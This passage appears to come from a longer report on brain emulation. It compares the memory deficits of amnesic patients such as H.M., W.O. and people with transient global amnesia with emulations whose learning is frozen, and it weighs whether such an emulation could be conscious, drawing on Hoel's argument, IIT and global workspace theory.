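Scoville and Milner wrote that Molaison would have seemed fairly normal to a casual observer. He was polite and well spoken, and his family thought his personality had not changed. He liked jokes. Munoz (2014) recounts that when a researcher locked his keys in a room and said he had forgotten them, Molaison replied that at least the researcher would remember where they were.

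H.M. once told the researchers that "every day is alone in itself". At home, he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting faster, and reread magazines as if they were new. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was even if he had used it the day before. During a hospital stay in 1966, he rang for the nurse on three nights to ask where he was and how he had got there.

His feelings about an event could fade nearly as fast as his knowledge of it. Before that hospital stay, he had visited his mother three times in a week while she recovered from a minor operation. On the way to Boston he remembered none of the visits, but he felt uneasy and kept wondering whether something was wrong with one of his parents. The researchers explained the situation to him several times. By the next day he was no longer worried and seemed unaware that anyone had been ill.

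After his father died in December 1967, Molaison started work at a state rehabilitation centre, where his typical tasks included mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display. He went every weekday, but after six months he could not describe the building, the job or the route there. Someone else had to arrange the work and drive him to it. Milner and colleagues judged him totally incapable of looking after himself.

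### The dispute over his consent and care

Scoville and Milner wrote that the operation had the "understanding and approval of the patient and his family". In their paper, they did not say what Scoville had told Molaison and his family about the risks. Nobody had expected amnesia, although a psychiatric patient also lost her memory after an equally large removal, apparently some months before Molaison's. Her doctors did not notice at the time because she was so disturbed. Scoville and Milner published their results partly to warn other surgeons.

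The journalist Luke Dittrich, Scoville's grandson, revived the argument in his 2016 book *Patient H.M.*, which criticised both the operation and the decades of research that followed. He questioned how Molaison could have consented to so many experiments, and whether the conservator a court eventually appointed to decide for him was the right person. He also reported that Corkin had spoken of destroying some of her records, and accused her of trying to keep the frontal scar out of print. Corkin had died shortly before the book appeared. Her department at MIT rejected the accusations, saying that the records still existed, and many other scientists signed a letter defending her.

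The published record favours Corkin to some extent on the frontal scar, because she co-wrote the 2014 post-mortem paper that describes it, but it does not show what she wanted before publication. Molaison and his conservator both signed the form donating his brain. The doubt about the experiments is harder to remove. He could agree to a test on the day, and he told Corkin he was glad that what Scoville learned from him had helped other people, but he could not look back over years of testing and decide that he had had enough.

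### Comparing H.M. with a frozen emulation

The mirror-drawing experiment shows that a person can acquire a skill without most of the entorhinal cortex and half of the hippocampus. It does not show whether the skill needed new connections, because Molaison's motor cortex could still grow synapses while he practised, as a mouse's does when it learns to reach for a seed. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an emulation with frozen wiring could learn new skills.

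His failure to learn facts is equally weak evidence against the emulation. He failed because surgery had removed tissue that the emulation would still have. Its hippocampus would receive signals from the rest of the cortex, and hippocampal synapses could still strengthen with the wiring frozen, so the emulation could probably recall in the evening what it had eaten for lunch.

Over longer periods, the emulation's strengths and weaknesses might be close to the reverse of Molaison's. He could no longer learn most things quickly, but he could still learn the layout of a house or a new movement through months or years of repetition. In mice, this slow learning has the clearest links to new connections in the cortex. An emulation that moved into his bungalow might know where the kitchen was by the first afternoon but have trouble retaining that knowledge for years. This is only a plausible guess,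 because existing synapses may do more of the slow learning than the mouse experiments suggest.

An emulation with frozen wiring would be worse than Molaison at almost every kind of learning. It could not improve at mirror drawing from one day to the next, or make fewer errors with the fragmented drawings an hour later. Priming might last a few seconds, while the relevant neurons were still active or their synapses had not yet recovered.

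An emulation with frozen wiring could even have trouble with working memory, which Molaison did not. The fast strengthening that Fiebig and Lansner think new combinations require could still occur in his cortex, so his ability to remember two unrelated words by rehearsing them does not show that neural activity and short-term synaptic changes are enough. But he forgot new faces within about two minutes if something distracted him, so any such strengthening in his cortex could not bring a new memory back on its own.

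The table compares the four cases. The entries for both emulations assume an accurate scan.

| | Healthy person (observed) | H.M. (observed) | Wiring-frozen emulation (inferred) | Learning-frozen emulation (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Normal | Near normal, but contents lost when distracted | Probably normal | Probably normal for familiar items, doubtful for new combinations |
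| Old memories | Facts and specific events | Facts mostly kept, few or no specific events in later tests | Kept at first, with gradual overwriting possible | Kept, with no overwriting |
| New facts after an hour | Many remembered | Almost none | Probably many | None, unless rehearsed throughout |
| New facts after a week | Some remembered | Almost none, except after heavy repetition | Uncertain, probably fewer than normal | None |
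| New skills | Improve with practice and can last for years | Several learned, one kept for nearly a year | Early progress likely, later progress and durability doubtful | No lasting improvement |

The two emulations would clearly differ in how they handled Molaison's job of mounting cigarette lighters. A learning-frozen emulation could probably do the work if the instructions stayed in view, but after six months it would be no faster than on its first morning. A wiring-frozen emulation could probably describe the job at home after its first day, which Molaison could not do after six months.

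## How do people manage whose new memories last only minutes or hours?

H.M. lived with severe amnesia for 55 years, but an emulation that ran for a single afternoon might be more like people who stop forming memories for a few hours and then recover, or people who forget each event after an hour or two. None of these people has frozen synapses, so how good the comparison is depends on what has gone wrong in each brain.

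### Transient global amnesia

In transient global amnesia, a person suddenly stops retaining new information and recovers within a day. The *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology* gives an average of six to eight hours for an attack. During it, people remember anything new for only 30 to 180 seconds. They are awake, can talk and always know who they are, but often don't know the date or what is going on. They ask again and again because they soon forget each answer.

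People usually keep their older abilities during an attack of transient global amnesia. The case report *Highlighting the classical MRI findings in transient global amnesia* lists language, spatial orientation and executive functions (such as planning) among the abilities typically preserved. According to the German guideline, people can drive, cook or walk through familiar surroundings during an attack. *Early bilateral hippocampal lesions in transient global amnesia* (Flynn, Lavoie and Laforce, 2014) describes a 65-year-old woman whose attack began after about six minutes of hard running. She was vaguely confused about where she was and what she was doing, but she phoned her husband and asked him to pick her up.

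People with this kind of memory loss may still be able to drive and cook partly because the information they need stays in view. A driver can see where the car is on the road, and a cook can see what is already in the pan. They would find it harder to remember things out of sight, such as whether they have added salt or why they set out on a drive.

Nobody knows what causes the attacks, though stress, pain and physical exertion can set them off. Brain scans have found lesions in CA1, part of the hippocampus, and the review *Forgetting the Unforgettable* (2022) suggests that neurons there are especially vulnerable to metabolic stress. The second part of the review (Sparaco, Pascarella and colleagues, 2022) warns that diagnosis can be difficult because doctors first have to rule out several similar sudden amnesias.

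A person having an attack of amnesia outwardly closely resembles an emulation with frozen wiring. Both would keep their identity, language and skills while losing track of the last few minutes. People who recover have a permanent gap in memory covering the attack, much as an emulation would remember nothing of a run after a reset.

During an attack, people often also lose access to memories of the preceding hours or days, which adds to their distress. An accurately scanned emulation should still have those memories. But synapses outside the hippocampus can presumably keep changing during an attack, and some of those changes may help people retain things for as long as three minutes. An emulation with learning frozen would lack that help and might forget faster. The attacks show that someone can talk, cook and ask for help for hours without forming lasting memories, but not that they could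 do so if every synapse kept a fixed strength.

### Sedatives and alcohol

Drugs can cause a similar gap in memory. A patient sedated with midazolam for a medical procedure may answer questions and turn over when asked, then remember none of it. In an alcohol blackout, which is different from passing out, a drinker may talk, pay the bill and get home, and the next day have no memory of the evening.

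Sedated or drunk people are poor stand-ins for a frozen emulation because the drugs also dull thought. Midazolam strengthens inhibitory signals in much of the brain, which makes people drowsy and inattentive, and alcohol impairs judgement and coordination. If a sedated man gives a confused answer, we can't tell whether he failed to link two new facts or was half asleep. His sensible answers are more informative because they show that even drugged people can hold some conversation they will never remember.

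The amnesia itself is also hard to measure. In *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children*, Viana, Moterane and colleagues (2021) studied young dental patients because nobody was sure how often sedation causes memory loss. A child who cannot recall the dentist's mask may have forgotten it or been too sleepy to notice it.

One way round this problem is to give the drug after the learning. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* describes patients who learned material while clear-headed and were tested on it after a general anaesthetic had worn off. Patients remembered less if they received the anaesthetic soon after learning, but remembered normally if the gap was longer. The paper estimates that the drug can affect memories formed up to about 30 to 60 minutes before the injection.

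So something in the first hour seems to help a human memory survive. Propofol disrupts so much brain activity that the experiment cannot show what it is. The drug might have kept existing synapses from changing or new ones from growing, or stopped neurons from replaying what the patient had just learned.

### The man with a 90-minute memory

On 14 March 2005, a 38-year-old member of the British Armed Forces went to a dentist in Germany for root-canal treatment. Researchers call him W.O., and Robson (2015), who interviewed him for the BBC article *My dentist saved my tooth, but wiped my memory*, calls him William. He had returned from his grandfather's funeral the night before, and that morning he played volleyball for 45 minutes and worked through some emails. He remembers getting into the dentist's chair and being injected with local anaesthetic, but almost nothing since.

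The dentist noticed a problem only after asking W.O. to take off his protective dark glasses. W.O. was pale and could hardly stand. When his wife arrived, he was lying on a couch with staring eyes and was surprised to see her. He spent three days in hospital, where he could remember new events for only a few minutes. Doctors suspected that a reaction to the anaesthetic had caused a brain haemorrhage, but they found no sign of injury. The family moved back to England, where Gerald Burgess, a clinical psychologist in Leicester, assessed W.O.

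Ten years later, W.O. could retain new events for about 90 minutes. He still woke each morning believing that he was in Germany and had a dental appointment that day. He and his wife had written notes explaining what had happened, which he kept on his phone in a file called "First thing – read this". When Robson spoke to him, he had just learned once again that his daughter and son, whom he remembered as young children, were 21 and 18. His earlier memories were still clear. For example, he could describe meeting the Duke of York at a Ministry of Defence briefing. According to the University of Leicester's *Case of memoryloss man like nothing we have ever seen before*, his personality had not changed, and he ran his life with an electronic diary and prompts.

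W.O. solved a complex maze that Burgess gave him, but three days later he made the same errors and took just as long to relearn it. Unlike H.M., he therefore seems to lose new skills as well as new events, although one maze is a narrow test.

He had retained one new fact in those ten years, that his father had died, although he could not remember the last days at his father's bedside. Robson attributes the memory of the death to the strength of the man's grief. Repetition may also have helped, since a death in the family comes up often.

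### What might explain W.O.'s amnesia

Burgess and the psychiatrist Bhanu Chadalavada published the case in 2015 and proposed that W.O. forms memories normally but loses them because a later stage of consolidation fails. In a statement reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Amazing Case of Man With 90 Minute Memory*, Burgess suggested that the cause was a shortage of the new proteins the brain needs to restructure its synapses. He pointed out that W.O. forgets at about the time those proteins should take effect, and that lasting memories of both events and skills appear to need them.

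Mice given protein-synthesis blockers show a similar pattern, but Burgess calls his idea speculation. He also says there is too little evidence to blame the anaesthetic or the root canal. The fault would have to be very specific, because a brain that could make no new proteins would not keep working for ten years. Even if he is right, W.O. would be an imperfect match for an emulation with frozen wiring, since a protein shortage would also prevent lasting changes at existing synapses.

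John Aggleton, a memory researcher at Cardiff University, told Robson he would like more detailed tests of the connections between distant parts of W.O.'s brain. Some of the wiring around the hippocampus might be missing even if no cells were damaged. That would make W.O. more like H.M., whose hippocampus had lost most of its input. But missing wiring would not easily explain the maze, because H.M. could learn and keep new skills.

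The cause might also be psychological. Becker's Dental's *5 notes on man who lost memory after a routine dental anesthesia*, a trade-press summary, reports that doctors first diagnosed dissociative amnesia, memory loss that usually follows psychological trauma and involves no visible brain damage. But Burgess found W.O. emotionally healthy, and W.O.'s wife said he had suffered no trauma. A grandfather's funeral is stressful, but most people go through something similar without losing their memory.

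*The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* (Staniloiu and Markowitsch, 2012) describes a young woman who kept new information for only one to four hours for more than 15 years after a whiplash injury. Her memories from before the accident stayed vivid. The paper classes her amnesia as functional, meaning that nobody could trace it to brain damage, but such memory loss can be entirely real to the patient. It also explains that dissociative amnesia can follow a minor injury and that doctors sometimes find no psychological trigger.

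Burgess and Chadalavada compared W.O. with four earlier patients who had also learned normally and then forgotten everything within hours or days. Burgess mentions that a few similar cases followed whiplash or another spinal emergency. He may therefore be explaining the same kind of patient as Staniloiu and Markowitsch, but in a different way.

The case of a woman known as FL shows why it matters how researchers test such patients. After a car accident in 2005, she reported that her memory worked normally all day but that she lost each day's events when she slept at night. Smith, Frascino and colleagues studied her in *Losing memories overnight* (2010). *The woman whose new memories are erased each night* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how they showed her pictures from previous days mixed with pictures from the same day. She recognised the older pictures as well as healthy people did, provided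 she believed she had seen them that day, so her brain had evidently kept them overnight.

Smith and colleagues did not think FL was lying. Healthy volunteers whom they asked to fake her symptoms grew more confident as the tests went on, whereas she grew less confident. They suspected that her beliefs about memory loss had unconsciously shaped her symptoms, and that those beliefs perhaps came from the film *50 First Dates*, whose heroine forgets each day overnight. FL said she had not seen it, though its star was her favourite actress. She eventually coped by setting an alarm to wake her after every three and a half hours of sleep, so that she no longer felt she had lost the day. The diagnosis is open to dispute, and a critique published by the Center for Inquiry (2011), an American organisation that promotes scientific scepticism, cites the paper on FL as an example of a poorly documented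 case report.

FL also had trouble learning new movements, so W.O.'s failure to retain the maze does not rule out a functional cause. Researchers could try the same trick on him by mixing in pictures he had seen the day before. If he recognised them as well as healthy people do, that would be strong evidence against the theory of failed consolidation.

Epilepsy provides better evidence that a brain can learn normally and then lose the memory hours later. *Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting Can Become Apparent Within 3–8 Hours of Wakefulness* reports on 11 people with transient epileptic amnesia, a form of epilepsy that starts late in life. They and 16 healthy people learned four lists of words in the morning. The patients' extra forgetting became apparent three to eight hours later, while they were still awake, and neither group forgot any more during the first night.

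In *Sleep-dependent memory consolidation and accelerated forgetting*, Atherton, Nobre and colleagues (2014) examine a rival theory, that sleep fails to strengthen these patients' memories as it should. If so, the loss might appear only after they had slept, but the 11 patients forgot during the day. Their problem was much milder than W.O.'s, and the researchers had chosen people who already forgot unusually fast over a week. The result makes a biological fault like the one proposed for W.O. more believable but does not identify the fault.

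W.O.'s case shows that a man can know who he is, hold a conversation and follow written prompts for ten years while remembering almost nothing for more than 90 minutes. The cause of his amnesia is still unknown, so we cannot use his case to infer how long a memory lasts without new synapses.

### Living alone with notes and alarms

W.O. lives with a wife who can tell him what he has forgotten, but J.C., another British patient, lived alone. He was 20 when a weakened artery burst in his brain, and when he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly could not remember anything from one minute to the next. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) describes how he built a system of notes, alarms and recordings that let him live by himself and work. The account draws on notes that J.C., his aunt and his psychologist kept over ten years.

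Each part of such a system makes up for a weakness in the others. Suppose J.C. promised on Monday to phone someone on Thursday. A note would preserve the promise, but if he had forgotten the promise, he would have no reason to look for the note. An alarm on Thursday could remind him to check it. A recorder would help when he needed the details of a conversation but could not write fast enough.

None of this restored J.C.'s memory, and he was still refining his system after a decade. Psychologists who work with amnesic patients have found little evidence that training improves memory in general, so some teach the specific facts and skills a patient needs for a particular task, such as how to use a planner. A patient who opens a planner at the same times every day may eventually do so out of habit, through procedural memory, without remembering any of the lessons.

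People also take cues from their surroundings. Staniloiu and Markowitsch describe a man, amnesic after carbon monoxide poisoning, who once worked out that it must be Sunday because he was wearing a suit. But such cues didn't stop him from continuing to introduce his wife as his fiancée after they married in 1933, and he was always as happy to see her as if he had just fallen in love.

Not everyone can do what J.C. did. Wilson followed people with memory impairments over the long term and found that age, the severity of the memory loss and any other mental impairments were important predictors of who would become independent (*A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, 1996). J.C. was young, which probably helped.

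### Angie

A head injury in 1985 left a woman known as Angie with profound amnesia. Duff and colleagues tested her at age 50 (*Successful life outcome and management of real-world memory demands*, 2008). Her IQ was 126, but she scored only 49 on a general memory index with an average of 100. H.M. scored 64 and 67 on an older memory scale, so by this rough comparison her memory was at least as bad as his. Yet she held a job and had a family life.

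*Effects of hippocampal amnesia on discourse following traumatic brain injury* (2011) reports that she also succeeded in her studies and could hide her memory impairment in everyday settings, even in conversation. Other patients may seem healthier than they are without trying to hide anything. *Artery of Percheron infarction with persistent amnesia* describes a woman whose attention and social skills were so well preserved after a stroke that the people around her found it extremely difficult to judge how much memory she had lost. An emulation might likewise pass for normal in a short conversation, so its operators would have to test its memory directly.

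Duff and colleagues emphasise that Angie knew which of her abilities had survived and which had not. Patients without this insight are much harder to help, because a person who believes his memory works has little reason to write anything down. Staniloiu and Markowitsch mention a professor who could retain new events for only seconds. He described his memory as normal, and when pressed admitted only that he forgot jokes and dreams.

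Angie's sense of who she was also kept maturing after her injury. Something in her brain was presumably still changing, however slowly, and she had had more than two decades to build her routines.

Researchers tend to publish cases like hers because they are exceptional. Another woman was living a full and mostly independent life 18 years after losing much of her hippocampus, but she relied on a large network of family and friends.

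### Would notes help an emulation?

An emulation with frozen wiring could use notes only if it already knew how. Most people do, after years of checking calendars and reading messages. But the emulation could never make a new routine automatic. If its operators gave it an unfamiliar filing system, it would need instructions every time, and they would have to be in plain view.

The simplest solution would be for the person to practise before the scan. They could spend a few months using the same alarms and noticeboard that the emulation would have, until checking them became a habit that the scan would include. The operators could also word each alarm so that it required no training, for example "Read the board on your left".

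The notes would have to be short. People typically read about 250 words a minute, so someone who retained things for two minutes would start to forget the beginning of a note after about 500 words. A learning-frozen emulation might do worse, because it might have only working memory. It would do best with a single instruction that stayed in view. Longer notes would take up time even for W.O., who would lose a sixth of his day if he had to spend 15 minutes rereading them every 90 minutes. Copies of an emulation would need similar briefing time.

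People with amnesia may not think to check even a good note when they need it. An architect who remembers that a client has a bad knee will probably think of it when drawing a staircase, but one with amnesia would have to check the notes at that moment without knowing that they contained anything relevant. An emulation's operators could program its computer to show the note whenever the emulation started drawing stairs, but they would have to foresee which facts would matter.

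The emulation would also depend heavily on whoever controlled its notes. W.O. wrote his morning file with his wife, whom he remembers and trusts. An emulation that forgot everything within minutes could not notice that somebody had rewritten its file, so it would need another way to check, such as a record its operators could not alter.

A wiring-frozen emulation would start with an easier task than J.C. or Angie, because it would probably remember for at least some hours that it had written a note and where it had put it. It might struggle months later, when it had forgotten more and needed its notes to fill larger gaps. J.C. and Angie developed their routines over years, in brains that could still grow synapses. If such slow learning needs new connections, notes might help the emulation less than they helped J.C. But a simple habit, such as checking a phone when it rings, might only require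 strengthening existing synapses, and most people scanned today would already have that habit.

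## Could an emulation that does not learn be conscious?

"Conscious" here means having subjective experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, which is what the Roadmap's level 6b requires. People with severe amnesia clearly have experiences, including ones they forget within minutes, but an emulation that does not learn would retain even less than they do. On some theories of consciousness it would feel nothing, however normally it talked, while on others freezing its wiring would make no difference. Researchers have proposed hundreds of theories and have no agreed way to choose between them, so every answer depends on a theory that may be wrong.

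The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the most direct argument that consciousness needs learning. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026), he tries to prove, without first deciding which theory of consciousness is right, that language models are not conscious.

### Hoel's argument

Hoel starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. Researchers use the theory to predict what someone is experiencing from the workings of their brain. They separately infer the experience from what the person says and does, such as pressing a button when they see a flash. If the predictions and the inferences consistently disagree, the theory is false.

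Hoel's first premise is that an acceptable theory must be able to fail this test. A theory that says anything that acts conscious is conscious can never fail, because its predictions only repeat the inferences from behavior. Hoel calls such theories trivial and assumes they are false.

The second premise is that a lookup table, a list of the right output for every possible input, could replace a language model without changing the outward behaviour. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, a critical blog post from June 2026, illustrates this with two chips that multiply single-digit numbers. One chip works out 7 × 8 in several steps, while the other reads off 56 from its 100 stored answers, but nobody could tell them apart by typing in numbers.

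Hoel's third premise is that no acceptable theory implies that the table is conscious. The table has almost no inner activity, so a theory could imply this only on the basis of the table's answers, which would make the theory trivial. A theory that implies that the language model is conscious and the table is not also fails, because it makes different predictions about two systems that give researchers identical evidence. Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory can imply that the model is conscious, and therefore that the model is not conscious.

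The same reasoning would cast doubt on human consciousness if a table could replace a person. Hoel answers that people learn continually, and a fixed table cannot replace a system whose answers change with experience, provided that researchers test for learning as well as for single responses. A theory based on learning isn't trivial either, because a brain can learn something without yet showing it, so the theory's predictions can differ from what researchers infer. Hoel presents continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and he allows that some other property might also avoid the problem.

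The weakest step in Hoel's argument is the last, from what a testable theory of consciousness could imply to what is true. It assumes that such a theory exists. Without that assumption, he acknowledges, he can conclude only that no informative theory could ever imply that a language model is conscious.

### Would a frozen emulation count as static?

The argument does not seem to apply to a wiring-frozen emulation, whose synapses still change strength. A learning-frozen emulation is a harder case because its long-term synaptic strengths are fixed, as a language model's connections are after training.

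Hoel defines a static system as one in which identical inputs at different times "cannot possibly yield different outputs", leaving aside randomness and any internal changes that the inputs did not cause. By this definition, a learning-frozen emulation is not static. Suppose someone asks it to repeat the last word it heard. The request is the same each time, but the answer depends on whether the word was "piano" or "violin", because hearing the word changed the emulation's activity.

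Other passages in Hoel's paper support this reading. He counts changes to internal memory as a form of learning, and says people rely on continual learning to keep track of what someone has just said in a conversation. A basic language model has no such internal record, so it receives the whole conversation again with every new message. An emulation would hear each sentence once and hold on to it in its own activity, as a person does.

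Treating everything the emulation has seen and heard since it started as one long input brings the problem back. Apart from random noise, an emulation that does not learn will always respond the same way if it starts from the same saved state and has the same history. A table with an entry for every possible history could therefore match it. Hoel's method does not require anyone to build this table, which would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^60 possible sequences of just 20 words, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

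*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019), on which Hoel builds, applies a similar idea to neural networks. Signals can travel in loops in a recurrent network but only one way in a feedforward network. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network that produces the same outputs to any desired accuracy. The feedforward network can preserve activity over time by copying it from each layer to the next, so it needs more layers the longer it runs. An emulation that does not learn is roughly a recurrent network with fixed connections, so in principle a feedforward network could match its outputs for any set period.

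O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues have since argued that a fixed feedforward network cannot replace a recurrent one whose connections change with use. Hoel accepts the result but points out that many of their proofs assume limited resources, so those proofs do not rule out an infinitely large fixed system that contains every possible history.

Hoel rejects the history table for another reason. He says it is not a true substitute because its input must include a record of the past, whereas the original system needed only the latest sentence. Someone could attach a notebook that records each sentence and passes the full record to the table. The combined device would then take in the same sentences as the emulation, but its internal memory would change, which makes it a learner by his definition.

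*Time consciousness* raises a different problem for the unfolding argument, which assumes that a system receives an input at one moment and gives its output at a later one. In a conversation, an emulation would hear new sounds while it was still replying to earlier ones. This is probably not a serious obstacle for software, because software already runs in small time steps and the table could supply a new output at every step.

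If the history table is a fair substitute, however, Hoel's argument applies to healthy people too. A living brain's responses also depend on its starting state and everything that has happened to it since. In the Roadmap's equation x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the state x includes synaptic strengths as well as neural activity, so learning changes x but not the rule f. A large enough table could therefore replace a learning person, and learning would no longer exempt people from Hoel's argument. If the table is not a fair substitute, his argument applies to neither the person nor the learning-frozen emulation.

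Hoel could separate the two cases by saying that only lasting changes count as learning. He suggests that every experience may have to leave a trace, and a learning-frozen emulation would fail that requirement if the trace had to last. But he only speculates about this at the end of the paper, and his formal definitions set no minimum duration. As it stands, his proof does not show that a learning-frozen emulation would be unconscious.

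### Replies to Hoel

*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, an early blog reply to Hoel, objects that the table for a language model could never exist. Pythia 12b, a fairly small model, needs about 40 gigabytes of storage, but the post calculates that a table of all its possible outputs would need about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes, more than data centres on every planet in the galaxy could hold. The post argues that because nobody could ever observe how the table behaves, it cannot provide evidence that contradicts a theory.

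An unsigned reply beneath the post, evidently from Hoel, says that a theory's failure should not depend on whether anyone has the resources to build the machine that would refute it. He argues that if mathematicians could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, physicists would worry even if it were too big to build. He adds that his proof could use other substitutes, such as the shortest program that gives the same outputs.

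His reply seems right about what could refute a theory, but the blog post has a good point about evidence. Anything that holds a long, sensible conversation in the real world must have complex inner workings, because a lookup table that could do the same would not fit in the galaxy. The builders of an emulation would also know what those workings were.

*Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* argues that Hoel succeeds only by assuming that two major views are false. Illusionism holds roughly that consciousness, as people usually conceive of it, is an illusion, and that the task is to explain why they believe they have it. Interactionist dualism holds that the mind is not physical but affects the body. Hoel says that theories that explain only why people claim to be conscious risk being trivial, and he lists dualism as another possible example. Someone who accepts either view therefore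 has little reason to accept his first premise. *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, a follow-up by the same blogger, complains that Hoel never defines consciousness.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) make a criticism of the unfolding argument that is more useful for emulations. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, they say the argument's defenders seem to describe what a system does too coarsely, with little attention to its specific properties. A table and an emulation might give the same answers, but the emulation would also go through the same intermediate steps as the original brain. If those steps matter for consciousness, we can conclude little about the emulation from the table. Hoel would answer that we can't tell from outward behaviour whether they matter.

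### Learning to be conscious

Cleeremans (2011) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, his "radical plasticity thesis" that consciousness is something the brain learns to do. He compares a person with a thermostat, which responds to temperature but does not know that it does, and does not care whether the room is hot or cold. He thinks experience requires both the knowledge and the caring, and that both must be learned.

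Cleeremans thinks learning alone is not enough for consciousness, and a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986 illustrates why. The network learned facts about an English family and an Italian family, such as who was married to whom, and developed internal signals that distinguished the two nationalities, although its inputs did not specify nationality. According to Cleeremans, it still knew nothing about those signals. In his view, a conscious brain also learns to describe its own activity to itself, so that it can use what it knows.

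An emulation of an adult would start with decades of this learning already done. The scan would preserve the person's ability to recognise their own states, along with their likes and dislikes. The emulation would acquire these by copying, but the original brain would have learned them, unlike preferences that an engineer programmed into a thermostat. If consciousness needs only a history of learning, an emulation that cannot learn could be conscious.

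Cleeremans supports this reading when he says that experiences occur only in those who "have learned" to know and care about their states. But he also says that the brain continuously learns to describe its activity through plasticity. That could mean that consciousness stops when learning stops, or only that healthy brains keep getting better at describing their activity. Hoel sees the same ambiguity in learning-based theories generally, and says that some may require only past learning for consciousness.

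The history reading fits Cleeremans's reasons better. The thermostat falls short because it lacks certain knowledge and preferences, which a frozen emulation would have. In *Consciousness* (2008), an earlier version of the thesis, Cleeremans holds that how conscious a representation is depends on properties it gains through learning, such as strength and stability over time. A frozen emulation's familiar experiences might then be as vivid as the original person's. But unfamiliar ones, such as the sensations of a strange simulated body, might remain dim because the emulation could never learn to represent them well.

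### Global workspace and integrated information

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. If you notice the smell of smoke, for example, you can talk about it, remember earlier fires and decide to leave. On the usual account, sensory areas create the content and a frontal and parietal network broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

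Broadcasting uses connections that already exist, so freezing should not prevent it. Doerig and colleagues describe a toy workspace made entirely of feedforward networks, in which no connection needs to change during operation. Global workspace theory therefore suggests that both a wiring-frozen and a learning-frozen emulation could be conscious. A learning-frozen emulation might quickly lose new combinations of ideas, as Fiebig and Lansner's theory implies, but it could still broadcast what it was seeing or remembering at the time.

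Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a property of a system's causal structure. Its measure, phi, depends on how the system's parts affect one another. To calculate phi, researchers would in principle set the system to each of its possible states and record what happened next. A feedforward network has a phi of zero, so under IIT it is unconscious, even if it behaves exactly like a recurrent network with a high phi.

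Over a few milliseconds, learning barely alters how one neuron affects another. Freezing learning in a living brain should therefore hardly change its phi at that moment. Critics quoted in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* object that, under IIT, even an inactive grid of logic gates can be conscious. If so, a system that does not learn can presumably be conscious too.

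In *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be*, O'Reilly-Shah criticises IIT for claiming that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, while defining phi by what the system does next. He adds that phi has to be recalculated whenever a brain's connections change. The connections in a frozen brain would not change, so IIT would be simpler to apply.

A digital emulation has a more basic problem under IIT, because in that theory consciousness depends on the physical parts of the computer. An ordinary processor has the same circuits whether it is running an emulation or a spreadsheet. The emulated synapses are numbers in its memory, with no physical link between one emulated neuron and the next. Hoel, citing work by Findlay and colleagues, says that even a simulated brain would not be conscious under IIT. This applies equally to frozen emulations and to ones that learn normally.

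Special hardware might avoid this. Usher and colleagues explain that, under IIT, non-biological systems can be conscious if they have the right network structure. Builders could perhaps make a physical unit for every neuron and connect the units to match the scan. Frozen wiring might make that easier, since the connections could be permanent.

The unfolding argument is also a reason to doubt IIT's conclusion. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still say that they enjoyed the sound of rain, but on theories like IIT their experience of it might have changed or vanished, and no report could reveal the difference. They conclude that such theories are either false or untestable, so an emulation's builders should not treat a low phi as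 proof that it is not conscious.

### Freezing learning for one second

Suppose an emulation is watching a bird fly past when its operators turn off its learning for one second. The emulation could almost certainly describe the bird's flight immediately afterwards, because its neural activity would have continued throughout.

The table shows what each view seems to imply. The entries are inferences, and they assume an accurate emulation on an ordinary computer.

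| View | Learning frozen for one second | Learning frozen for good | Only wiring frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Conscious | Probably conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious, even before the freeze | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Cleeremans, if past learning is enough | Conscious | Probably conscious, perhaps dimly of unfamiliar things | Conscious |
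| Cleeremans, if learning must continue | Not conscious for that second | Not conscious | Probably conscious |
| Hoel, if brief internal changes count as learning | Possibly conscious | Possibly conscious | Possibly conscious |
| Hoel, if only lasting changes count | Not conscious for that second | Not conscious | Possibly conscious |

Hoel argues explicitly that if a theory bases consciousness on some property, that property must be present, without gaps, whenever a system counts as conscious under the theory. Otherwise, he says, an unconscious system could replace it during the gap, and the original problem would return. If the property is lasting change at synapses, the emulation experienced nothing for that second, even though it described the bird.

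This is awkward for a theory that has to match what people report, because the freeze changes the theory's prediction without changing what the emulation says immediately afterwards. Hoel uses the same kind of mismatch against other theories. He could reply that he relies only on substitutions that upset all or nearly all of a theory's predictions, and he leaves open whether smaller mismatches count. The emulation's testimony isn't decisive either, because it might not have noticed if its experience had stopped for a second.

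Anyone who claims that consciousness requires ongoing learning also needs to specify how long learning can pause before consciousness stops, and why. To save computing power, builders might update an emulation's neural activity every millisecond but its synaptic strengths only every tenth of a second. It would be strange if the emulation lost consciousness between synaptic updates. Hoel does not specify a maximum pause. The experiment he cites on place cells in mice shows that synapses can change within seconds, but not that such changes accompany every experience.

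### Why amnesia does not settle the question

H.M. could talk about worries that he soon forgot, and people can be visibly distressed during an attack of transient global amnesia. If we believe what they say at the time, people can have experiences that they later can't recall. So an emulation's inability to recall the past hour would not be evidence that it had been unconscious.

These patients cannot show that consciousness survives without any learning, because none of them had stopped learning entirely. H.M. could still learn skills, W.O. retains new events for a while, and some synapses presumably keep changing during an attack of transient global amnesia. Hoel could attribute their consciousness to the learning that remained, while a supporter of global workspace theory could say that this learning played no part in it.

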